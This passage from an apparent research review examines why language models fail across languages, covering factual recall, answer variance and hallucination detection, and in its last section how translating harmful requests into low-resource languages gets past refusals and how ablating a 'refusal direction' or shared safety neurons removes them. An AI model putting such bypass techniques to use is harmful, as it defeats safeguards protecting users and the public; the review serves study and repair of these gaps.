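Harrasse and colleagues found a middle-layer failure in a simpler task. They compared attribution graphs for the prompt 'The opposite of "men" is' in five languages. In the model trained on 90% English, the graph for English, which the model answered correctly, contained a group of features for men and women. The graphs for languages in which the model answered wrongly lacked this group, and a competing group that copied "men" from the prompt seemed to determine the answer. In Arabic, the missing group did appear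 in models trained on 50% English or less.

When the researchers added this group to the Arabic run, the model gave the right answer. In another task, the model trained on 20% English failed to complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all" in Arabic, and strengthening the features for sports corrected the error. The evidence from these repairs is weakened because the researchers tried a range of strengths, up to 30 times the basic one, and chose those that worked best. A strong enough push towards "women" might produce that word whatever caused the original error.

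### Retrieving the answer

Even with the right representation of Canada, the model may retrieve the wrong city. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this is common, since in most of the errors they examined, the correct English answer never ranked first. According to Liu and colleagues, Lu's team also tried to repair retrieval by adding vectors to the middle layers to steer the model towards the process it uses to recall facts in English, and this improved recall in other languages. If the vectors contained nothing about the individual facts, the model must already have stored the facts it recovered.

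Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, traced how models answer questions that combine two facts. Asked for the capital of the country where the actor Anna Faris is a citizen, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. The researchers found that the model used some of the same neurons for the United States in several languages. In the English run, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) picked up the neurons for America, but in the Italian run the same head picked up those for Canada. When the researchers amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons by the same factor, the answer changed to "Washington". Misdirected attention does not explain the whole error, because Toronto is not the capital of Canada.

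The researchers then fine-tuned only the 40 attention heads that seemed most important for these questions, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy in eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. But tuning the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised it to 17.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right heads. Accuracy in English also rose, from 23.0% to 27.4%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from practice with this type of question, and less from repairing a fault specific to some languages.

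### Wording the answer

*Lost in Multilinguality* places the main failure in the last layers. When Llama 2 or BLOOM-560M gave a wrong answer, the correct one still rose in the rankings in the middle layers, much as in successful runs. The wrong answer overtook it only afterward. In Spanish, for example, Llama 2 named The Hague as the capital of the Netherlands after "Amsterdam" had ranked first in English. In Chinese, it gave Berlin instead of Bonn as the capital of West Germany. The paper reports average rankings and examples but not the share of errors that followed this pattern.

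To test the diagnosis, the researchers bypassed the last layers with a linear shortcut:

h_final ≈ W h_n + b

Here h_n stands for the activations at layer n, and h_final for those after the last layer. The researchers estimated W and b separately for each language from questions the model answered correctly, using 25 for each kind of fact. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, which removed about one in six errors in each model. In Llama 2, the shortcut started at layer 30, two layers after the switch to the target language began, so it replaced only the end of the switch. The shortcut may also encode which answers are typical, since it was based on correct answers to similar questions.

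In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many failures occur at this step, but in a different task. They asked two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They hypothesized that a model first finds the right concept and then fails to express it in the target language.

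Researchers used the logit lens to check whether the right word appeared in an earlier layer, in any language other than the original word's. Suppose it does for 75 of 100 words, but the final answer is right for only 35. The model then loses 40 correct answers at the last step, which is about 62% of its 65 failures.

On average, the last step accounted for 49.6% of failures for Aya-23 and 59.4% for Llama 3.1. Its share was more than half in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. The share was highest for low-resource target languages, reaching 91.1% when Llama 3.1 translated from Spanish into Marathi. It also depended on the source language. With Aya-23, the last step accounted for 71.6% of failures from Spanish but only 17.5% from Telugu, because the model often failed earlier, at understanding the Telugu word. In a smaller test with four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B lost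 fewer answers at the last step than the 8B model, but this step still accounted for a large share of its failures.

The two stages are not fully separate. When translating from Spanish, Aya-23 found the right concept 32.9 percentage points more often if the target language was English than if it was Amharic. This difference should be close to zero if the model found concepts independently of the target language.

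### A readable answer may not be one the model uses

These studies treat a correct word in the middle layers as a sign that the model has solved the problem, but later layers may not use a word that the logit lens can read. To test whether the readable answers were usable, *Lost in Multilinguality* took the top-ranked words from the layers where the shortcut started and translated them with Google Translate. Only 13.9% of the answers were correct for Llama 2 and 15.7% for BLOOM, far below the models' normal accuracy. The shortcut, which used all the activations at those layers, did much better. Some of the low accuracy may come from reading fragments of longer names, but the top-ranked word was a poor summary of what the model could use.

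The wrong answer may also be present in the middle layers. The paper tracked the correct answer in English and in the target language, but the wrong answer only in the target language. "Toronto" could therefore have ranked just behind "Ottawa" in English. The last layers would then have reversed the order of two close candidates, rather than replacing an answer that was clearly ahead.

Bafna and colleagues' method also makes success easy to find, because it counts a match in any of many languages, at any earlier layer. About 92% of the correct final answers had appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. This fits an internal translation step, but the earlier word could also be a by-product with no effect on the output.

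A more direct test would be to change the readable answer by replacing the representation of Ottawa with that of Paris in the Chinese run. If the output changes to the Chinese for "Paris", the model uses this representation. If the model still answers "Toronto", the error comes from another route. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of change in their experiments with opposites, but in prompts that the model had answered correctly.

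### What training repairs

Training is another way to test the diagnosis. If a model knows the facts but has trouble wording them, training should be able to improve its written answers without teaching it those facts. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared four training methods on OLMo 2 7B, which was trained mainly on English, and the multilingual Qwen2.5-7B. They built a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages for training and testing. They also tested the models' written answers to the questions from *Lost in Multilinguality*, excluding any that overlapped with the training data.

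Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately. DCO makes answer probabilities more similar across languages, and CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for other languages. The researchers' own version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question in all 12 languages, rewards each correct answer, and adds a bonus if all 12 are correct. The table shows changes in percentage points for OLMo and Qwen, in that order.

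| Method | Choosing an answer | Consistency (RankC) | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 / +6.9 | −0.6 / +3.3 | +1.3 / +2.8 |
| DCO | +0.9 / +5.2 | +5.9 / +5.9 | +6.3 / −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +2.9 | +1.6 / +1.1 | +11.8 / +5.6 |
| GRPO | +2.7 / +5.2 | −0.1 / +1.6 | +8.4 / +9.4 |

The first column covers nine higher-resource languages, and the last covers seven languages used in training. No method was best on every measure. DCO made Qwen's choices more accurate and more consistent without improving its written answers, so choosing an answer and producing one can fail separately. Similarly, further training OLMo on parallel texts in several languages barely changed its accuracy at choosing answers (−0.2 points) but lowered its accuracy at writing them by 7.5 points.

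GRPO also improved written answers in languages left out of the training, by 5.9 points in OLMo and 8.2 in Qwen. This suggests that it did more than teach new facts in particular languages. But the researchers found that most of OLMo's gain came from fewer incoherent answers, such as random numbers, the word "what" or mixtures of languages. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that GRPO repaired the step of translating a correct internal answer into the target language.

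The remaining errors differed by script. In languages with the Latin alphabet, OLMo often gave the right answer in English, such as "London" instead of the Spanish "Londres". In languages with other scripts, it more often answered in the right language but got the fact wrong. GRPO introduced almost as many new wrong-language answers as it corrected, mainly for proper names. The paper reports in one place that written accuracy fell only in Greek and Hebrew, but elsewhere that it fell in Russian.

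### Early, middle or late?

The tasks explain much of the disagreement, because each makes some failures easier to find than others.

| Study | Task | Failures it can hardly detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ravisankar and colleagues | Choose a letter after reading a text | Retrieving a stored fact, wording the answer |
| Bafna and colleagues | Translate a single word | Retrieving a stored fact |
| *Lost in Multilinguality* | Write the answer to a factual question | Recognising the entity |

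To translate a word, a model has to understand it and then write it in another language, with little to do in between. As one would expect, many failures occur at the writing step, especially in languages the model writes badly. The share of failures that Bafna and colleagues measured at this step should not be applied to factual questions, refusals or political answers.

The measured share of errors with a correct internal answer also depends on which languages the test accepts. Lu and colleagues found a correct internal answer in only 21.7% of factual errors, but they required the English answer to rank first. Bafna and colleagues accepted many languages, and English made up less than half of the correct words they found in the middle layers (48.5% in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23). The true share for factual questions is still uncertain, because testing only for English may miss correct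 answers and accepting many languages may count words that the model never uses.

The step at which recall fails also differs between models. Aya-23 often failed to understand Telugu words, while Llama 3.1 had much less trouble with the same words. English names helped OLMo 2 13B more than Gemma 3 12B, which could already translate almost all the names. A single model can also fail at several steps. Harrasse and colleagues' graphs of their small model showed problems with split words in the early layers and missing concepts in the middle, but fine-tuning on Arabic, German or Chinese changed the model's features most in the last layers. These late changes do not prove that the original fault was late, since training may compensate for an earlier weakness.

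None of the repairs for factual questions removed most of the errors. Adding English names removed about 23% of them in OLMo 2 13B and 11% in Gemma 3 12B, the linear shortcut removed 16% in Llama 2, and GRPO removed 18% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are hard to compare because scores can differ between studies by more than any repair changed them. On questions from the same set, OLMo 2 7B scored 38% in Liu and colleagues' study but about 18% in PolyFact, which selected and scored the questions differently.

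For factual questions, the evidence best supports failures at several steps, with the share at each step depending on the model and the language. Weak recognition matters most in models trained mainly on English, and poor wording matters most in languages that the model rarely writes. If a model answers "Toronto" in Chinese but "Ottawa" can be read from its internal states, the model had some access to the right answer, but a step before the last one may still have failed.

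## Is the knowledge missing in the weaker language, or only less certain?

The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy when a question comes in a language other than the one the model learned the answer in. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that the main cause of this gap in leading models is variation between a model's answers to the same question. For example, a model that answers "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada may answer "Ottawa" on the next attempt.

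### Biased and unbiased errors

One of their examples is Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation founded in 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year when asked in Hindi, the source language, but is often wrong in Hebrew. If the model can't retrieve the fact when asked in Hebrew, its answers should be unrelated to 1992. If it retrieves the fact with less confidence, they should scatter around 1992.

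A cross-lingual error is biased if the model's most probable answer in the target language differs from its most probable answer in the source language. It is unbiased if the most probable answer is the same in both but is less probable in the target language, so the model gives other answers more often. Neither term depends on whether the answer is correct. For example, if the most probable answer in Hindi (the source) is wrong and the error in Hebrew (the target) is unbiased, the most probable answer in Hebrew is the same wrong one.

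In the paper's model, every possible answer has a score, and the list of scores is z. The probabilities are:

source: softmax(αₛ z), target: softmax(αₜ z)

The scales αₛ and αₜ control how strongly the model favours the top answer. An unbiased error lowers the scale but leaves the scores z unchanged, while a biased error replaces z with scores that have a different top answer.

Taking many samples and choosing the most frequent answer separates missing knowledge from less certain knowledge. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B, and the model favours A in the source language. It answers A in 60% of samples in one target language and 40% in another. The table shows how often A is the most frequent answer in each target language.

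| Samples per vote | Unbiased (60% per sample) | Biased (40% per sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero takes less computation than repeated sampling, but may not reliably find the favourite answer. For Kreeda Bharti, Gemini answered 1986 every time at temperature zero, while its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. Piratla and colleagues suspect that zero temperature leads the model into unfamiliar sequences of tokens.

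A simpler reason may also be that the model chooses its answer one token at a time. Suppose it begins the year with "198" 40% of the time and with "199" 35% of the time. If it continues "198" to 1986 a quarter of the time and "199" to 1992 four fifths of the time, the overall probability is 10% for 1986 and 28% for 1992. At temperature zero the model still answers 1986, because it commits to "198" first. Experiments that always take the most probable token can therefore record a language-specific failure even when the model would give a different answer more often if sampled.

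### How much confidence carries over

If an error is unbiased, high confidence in the source language guarantees some confidence in the target. Let c be the probability of the top answer in the source language, m the number of possible answers, and γ the relative scale αₜ/αₛ. Then:

target confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c)/c)^γ)

A relative scale of 0.5 means taking the square root of every source probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With ten possible answers and a source confidence of 0.90, the worst case has nine wrong answers at 0.011 each. The square root is 0.949 for the top answer and 0.105 for each wrong answer. The nine wrong answers' square roots also add up to 0.949, so the target confidence after rescaling is 0.50.

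| Source confidence | Guaranteed in target, 10 possible answers | Guaranteed in target, 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The guarantee is weak for open questions with many possible answers, and it does not apply to biased errors.

### Questions from one Wikipedia only

To measure the gap, researchers need facts that a model probably learned in only one language. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages and had at least 100 views in a year. Gemini wrote a question about each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and corrected the translations, which left 384 questions in 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German (Tobias Meister).

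Goldman and colleagues found that facts transferred more easily between languages with the same script. They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Of the questions it answered correctly in the source language, it answered 62.3% correctly in other languages. Naming the source language raised this to 70.0%, and adding the article's original title raised it to 75.8%. The name of a language does not contain the answer, so the model probably had some of these facts but failed to retrieve them. But the hint also narrows the plausible guesses, which could explain part of the gain.

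Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used ECLeKTic and a version of the multiple-choice test MMLU in which the options appear in different languages. As they averaged over more samples, the answers in the source and target languages became more similar. They estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic cases and 95% of mixed-language MMLU cases are unbiased.

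### What the 90% measures

For ECLeKTic, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings separately for the source language and the 11 target languages, then measured the distance between the two averages. A question counted as unbiased if this was about as small as the distance between correct answers in different languages.

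The falling distance is weak evidence by itself, because averaging n samples removes noise whether or not there is a bias:

expected squared distance = squared distance between the true averages + noise/n

If the error is biased, the distance also falls, but it levels off above zero. Only the final distance can distinguish the two cases, and several features of the method may make that distance too small. Errors in different languages can cancel out, for example if the Hebrew answers are too early and the Japanese ones too late. A bias in only two of the 11 languages may barely move the average. The researchers also found that embeddings often differed mainly by script, so a small difference in meaning, such as 1986 instead of 1992, may be hard to detect.

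The MMLU estimate has a different weakness. When the top answer differs between the source and target languages, the method counts only the difference in the probability of the source language's top answer. If that answer has a probability of 60% in the source language and 30% in the target language, where another option has 70%, the question counts as 0.3 of a biased case. A test of only such questions would score 70% unbiased, even though the top answer changed on every question.

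Both estimates are shares of all questions, including those that the model answers equally well in every language, so they do not mean that variance causes 90% of the errors. On ECLeKTic, the ordinary gap between source and target accuracy was 3.8 to 13.4 percentage points. Biased errors on 10% of questions could account for the whole gap in three of the five models. But some of the apparent biases came from the test. For example, a Chinese translation had turned the "Rock Basement" festival into "Rock Cellar", and the model's answers improved when the researchers restored the name.

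In the Kreeda Bharti example, an average near the right year does not prove that the model has stored the year. A model that has stored only the fact that this is a modern Indian organisation would not give 1500 BC, which Piratla and colleagues use as the start of the range for a model without the founding year. It might give years between 1980 and 2005, and their average would be close to 1992.

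About 18% of ECLeKTic's questions have a year as the answer, which avoids the problems with embeddings because a program can compare years exactly. On these questions, averaging made the difference between source and target accuracy statistically insignificant in three of the four models reported. But 18% of 384 is about 70 different questions, too few to rule out a gap of several points.

The researchers also found that answers agreed more between languages when the model was more confident in the source language, as their bound predicts. Well-known facts could produce the same pattern, since a model is likely to be more confident about them and its training data is likely to include them in more languages.

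### Asking again or changing the language

Piratla and colleagues also put translations of the question into the prompt, leaving out any in the source language's script so the original question could not serve as a hint. The table shows the gap between source and target accuracy on ECLeKTic, in percentage points.

| Model | Question alone | With five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 3.1 |
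| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.4 | 8.5 |

Most of the improvement came from better answers in the target languages, though Gemini 2.5 Flash also became 2.3 points less accurate in the source languages. The method worked less well for facts from languages with smaller Wikipedias. For the Hebrew-Indonesian pair, the share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages fell from 46.6% to 31.0%, although this comparison used few questions. Besides reducing variance, translations may help the model recall a fact that it does not recall from the original wording.

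*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated sampling with a change of language. A model answered ECLeKTic questions directly, reasoned in the language of the question, or first chose a language to reason in. When the model gave 13 answers, a further step selected one.

| Method | Accuracy | Right answer at least once |
|---|---|---|
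| One direct answer | 38.4% | |
| One answer, reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% | |
| 13 answers, reasoning in the question's language | 50.6% | 71.6% |
| One answer, reasoning in a chosen language | 53.1% | |
| 13 answers, reasoning in chosen languages | 59.3% | 81.7% |

A single answer in a chosen language was slightly more accurate than a choice from 13 answers in the question's language. For example, the model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. It named the University of Buenos Aires, an obvious guess, when reasoning in English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when reasoning in Spanish. If the obvious guess is also the most frequent answer, taking more samples in English would only make the model repeat the error more consistently.

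Diskind and colleagues point out that the last column gives an optimistic estimate of what the models know, because a lucky guess also counts. But it does show that a right answer can be available without winning the vote. If that answer is the favourite in the source language, the error is biased by the definition above, even though the knowledge is not missing.

*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) used answers in other languages to choose among the answers a model had already given in the target language. This closed 55.3% and 78.2% of the gap between ordinary voting and always picking the correct answer when the model had given it. The other languages therefore helped identify correct answers, even though they could not add new ones.

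### What could make answers less certain?

Higher variance in a model's answers does not show where in the model the uncertainty begins. Unfamiliar names may be one cause. When Piratla and colleagues kept the names of people and places as written in the source language, 60% to 70% of the gap disappeared in Gemini 2.0 models. Liu and colleagues found similar gains from adding English names. If a model only half recognises a name, it could spread probability over several answers, so an early fault in recognition can appear as variance in the output.

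The claim that most knowledge is available but uncertain seems to conflict with the near-zero transfer that Gaber and colleagues measured when they trained models on invented facts. They controlled which language contained each fact, whereas ECLeKTic only assumes that a fact is rare in a language if it has no Wikipedia article in that language. Piratla and colleagues found that Pavagadh, a place name in a Hindi question, also appears on English and Korean web pages. Many English pages also give the year the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi was founded, which is the answer to another of their questions. Some of what looks like transfer may therefore be separate learning in several languages.

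Both results could also be correct if Gaber and colleagues' small models fail to connect the languages and the much larger leading models connect them weakly. Repeated sampling from models trained on invented facts would test this, because a missing fact should not appear more often than the alternatives, however many samples are drawn.

Variance explains a substantial part of the gap in the leading models of 2025, but how much is uncertain, and some wrong answers persist after many attempts. The evidence for these models therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the 90% figure suggests.

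### Does a wrong answer look the same inside the model in every language?

If a model is less certain in Urdu than in English, its activations may contain a sign of that uncertainty. Researchers use such signs to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. A common detector is a small classifier trained on activations labelled "right answer" or "wrong answer". Its score, AUROC, is the percentage chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

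Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors on four Llama and Mistral models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 64% lower in Bengali and 66% lower in Urdu than in English. Detectors trained and tested in the same language scored only 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu. The models therefore still produced a usable signal of their errors in languages where they made many more.

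Detectors trained only on English transferred badly to other languages. One that used attention scores, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token, scored 22% lower in German than in English and 35% lower in Urdu, where it did little better than guessing. A classifier needs labelled examples in each language, but one classifier can cover several languages. A single classifier trained on all five languages scored 67 in Urdu, compared with 70 for one trained on Urdu alone.

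Datta and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. For questions about capitals, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's entropy rose from 0.325 in English to 1.762 in Urdu. This fits the claim that models are less certain in weaker languages, but it does not show that their most probable answer stays the same.

In *CrossHallu* (July 2026), Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman reported better transfer in some models. They trained detectors on English answers to questions about common misconceptions and tested them on Arabic answers to the same set of questions. The table compares their scores with those of detectors trained on Arabic.

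| Model | Trained on English, tested on Arabic | Trained and tested on Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Aya-23-8B | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 63.4 | 79.4 |
| ALLaM-7B | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| SILMA-9B | 43.3 | 78.9 |

The English detector worked as well as the Arabic one for Phi-4-mini but failed for ALLaM and SILMA, the two Arabic-focused models. The signal of a wrong answer seems to be shared across languages in some models and largely specific to each language in others.

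The method may also explain why transfer was better than in the January study. Alansari and colleagues found that token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so they rescaled the measurements separately for each language. Without this step, a detector trained on English could flag ordinary Arabic answers as uncertain. Alansari and colleagues also measured changes between layers, while Datta and colleagues used the activations and attention scores of the last layer. Neither study tested which of these differences affected transfer. If a detector fails in a new language, a shared signal may still be present there on a different scale.

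### How often do models hallucinate in each language?

Estimates of how often models hallucinate also depend on how reliable the detector is. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five open models a text and a question about it, then used a classifier to find unsupported content in the answers. The first column below covers all five models, and the second leaves out the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

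| Language | Answers with unsupported content, all models | Without the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1–7% | 1–3% |
| German | 4–17% | 4–6% |
| Danish | 8–52% | 8–13% |
| Icelandic | 18–60% | 18–27% |

These rates measure how well a model keeps to a text it is given, not how often it fails to recall a fact. Thoresen and Smart also warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages, which would exaggerate the difference between English and Icelandic.

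Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found a different pattern in long answers to general questions. Across 30 languages, the share of hallucinated text had no apparent relation to the amount of online material in each language. Smaller models hallucinated more, as did models that support more languages. The team corrected its estimates for the detector's measured errors in each language, which may be one reason for the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and models. Neither study included the leading commercial models.

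## Why do models refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another?

Changing the language can make a model answer nearly every harmful request it would otherwise refuse. By contrast, a model that is less certain of a fact in Urdu than in English may still get it right most of the time.

### The gap in 2023 and today

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trace the evidence back to 2023, when Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. The requests got past its safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

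Those models are long out of date, but some small open models still have gaps of this size. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, tested four of them on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench*, the website of the benchmark, lists the refusal rates:

| Model | English | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 7% |
| Aya 23 8B | 80% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 24% |
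| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 59% |

National AI safety institutes found a much smaller gap when they jointly tested two larger open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) covered five kinds of harm in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. On average, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The acceptable share in every language was within about 10% to 15% of the share in English.

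These rates are not comparable with the Somali ones, because the institutes also used harmless prompts and a response could be acceptable without being a refusal. The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of harm. On prompts designed to override the model's instructions, at least one model scored only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. They were as likely to fail only in Cantonese as only in English, so two languages can have similar average rates even when many failures occur in only one of them. Most of the results come from a single run.

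Developers' reports on leading models show few harmful answers but include little detail about individual languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives one combined rate for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), 96.34% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate could be the same in all seven, or 26% of responses could be harmful in one language and none in the other six. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages.

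None of those seven languages is low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' definition, so these results do not cover the languages where open models fail most. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training outside English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages.

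The amount of text in a language only roughly predicts how often a model will refuse harmful requests in it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 572 harmful prompts in 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 10.0% in Thai, 25.0% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. Japanese has far more text online than Thai, but the model complied more often in Japanese.

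Refusal rates also depend on the method used to judge the answers. Wang and colleagues translated each answer into English and scored it with a safety classifier, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both tested the same three models on 572 harmful prompts from the same collection. In Yoruba, the two methods gave refusal rates of 43% and 67% for Gemma 2 9B, 26% and 44% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 17% and 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. These differences are too small to explain a 50-point gap between languages, but they could explain a 15-point gap.

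### Recognition or action?

A model can answer a harmful request in Swahili because its activations do not mark the request as harmful (a recognition failure), or because they do but the model still does not refuse (an action failure). Fixing a recognition failure probably requires more training in Swahili, while fixing an action failure might only require adjusting how strongly the existing signal triggers refusal.

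To look for such a signal, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations at one layer for each set. The harmfulness direction v is the difference between the two averages, rescaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Here μ_H is the average for harmful requests and μ_N the average for harmless ones. The harmfulness score of a new request x is the projection of its activations h(x) onto this direction:

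s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful request scores 6.4 and the average harmless one 1.4. A new request with activations (3, 2) scores 3.6, between the two.

A model could recognise harmful requests in a language and still never refuse them if its harm scores in that language are too low to trigger a refusal. The table shows invented scores for a model that refuses any request scoring above 5.

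| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests? | Would a lower threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 to 10 | 0 to 3 | Yes | Not needed |
| Language with shifted scores | 2 to 4 | −3 to 0 | No | Yes, a threshold of 1 separates them |
| Language with overlapping scores | −1 to 3 | −2 to 2 | No | Hardly, because many harmless requests would also exceed it |

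In the second row, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so a detector based on the score would have a perfect AUROC of 100, but the model still answers all the harmful requests. This would be an action failure, and the third row would be a recognition failure.

### Refusals share a mechanism across languages

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed with English prompts that a direction computed as a difference of averages, like this one, can control refusal. When they removed the direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

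Wang and colleagues tested whether the same direction works in other languages. They call it the refusal direction because they computed it only from harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse. Removing the English direction made models much more compliant in every language. In Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful prompts, compliance rose to 87%. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages.

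The directions were also nearly parallel across languages, which would explain why they are interchangeable. But outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were often less clearly separated. Wang and colleagues concluded that models have a shared refusal mechanism, which fails to respond in some languages because the model does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones clearly enough. This is closer to failing to recognize a harmful request than to recognizing it and failing to refuse.

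In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a shared mechanism using a different method. For each language, they selected the 5,000 neurons that responded most distinctively to unsafe requests. About a fifth of these neurons in Qwen3-8B and a quarter in Llama 3.1 8B were selected for every language they compared. Almost none would be shared by chance. Switching off the shared neurons raised the average rate of harmful answers across six languages from 16.4% to 69.1% in Qwen and from 26.5% to 71.6in Llama. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the averages by less than 3 percentage points. The shared neurons therefore matter for safety in several languages, but the experiment does not show whether they recognise harm or trigger the refusal.

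### A signal too weak to trigger a refusal

Aziz and colleagues argue that many of the failures are action failures. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages. On average, three small models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The drop from high- to low-resource languages was much larger in Qwen2.5-7B (from 85.6% to 28.8%) and Llama 3.1 8B (from 83.5% to 32.5%) than in Gemma 2 9B (from 94.5% to 70.3%). The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages.

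Their harmfulness direction, derived from ten high-resource languages, separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 85 in most of the 23 languages, and it also worked in low-resource ones. Removing the direction reduced refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to less than 15% in the other two models, which shows that it had a causal role in at least those languages.

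Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, as in the second row of the invented table. When the researchers added the direction to restore refusals, low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate. Both results fit a threshold that works for English and similar languages but is too high for Swahili or Khmer.

### How much can recalibration repair?

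If the signal is present but too low, setting a separate threshold for each language should restore many refusals. Aziz and colleagues tested this without retraining the models. They trained a small classifier on harmfulness scores along ten directions derived from the ten high-resource languages. The program adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a request harmful and removes that direction when the classifier labels the request harmless.

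They measured the result by selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero. The table shows average selectivity in six low-resource languages.

| Model | No repair | Calibrated on high-resource languages | With 64 examples from the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
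| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

The 64 examples, half of them harmful, improved selectivity in 17 of 18 model-language combinations. Without them, Llama did worse with the repair than with no repair, so its scores in low-resource languages seem to be on a different scale. The strongest competing method averaged 33.6 with the same data, no better than the models scored without repair.

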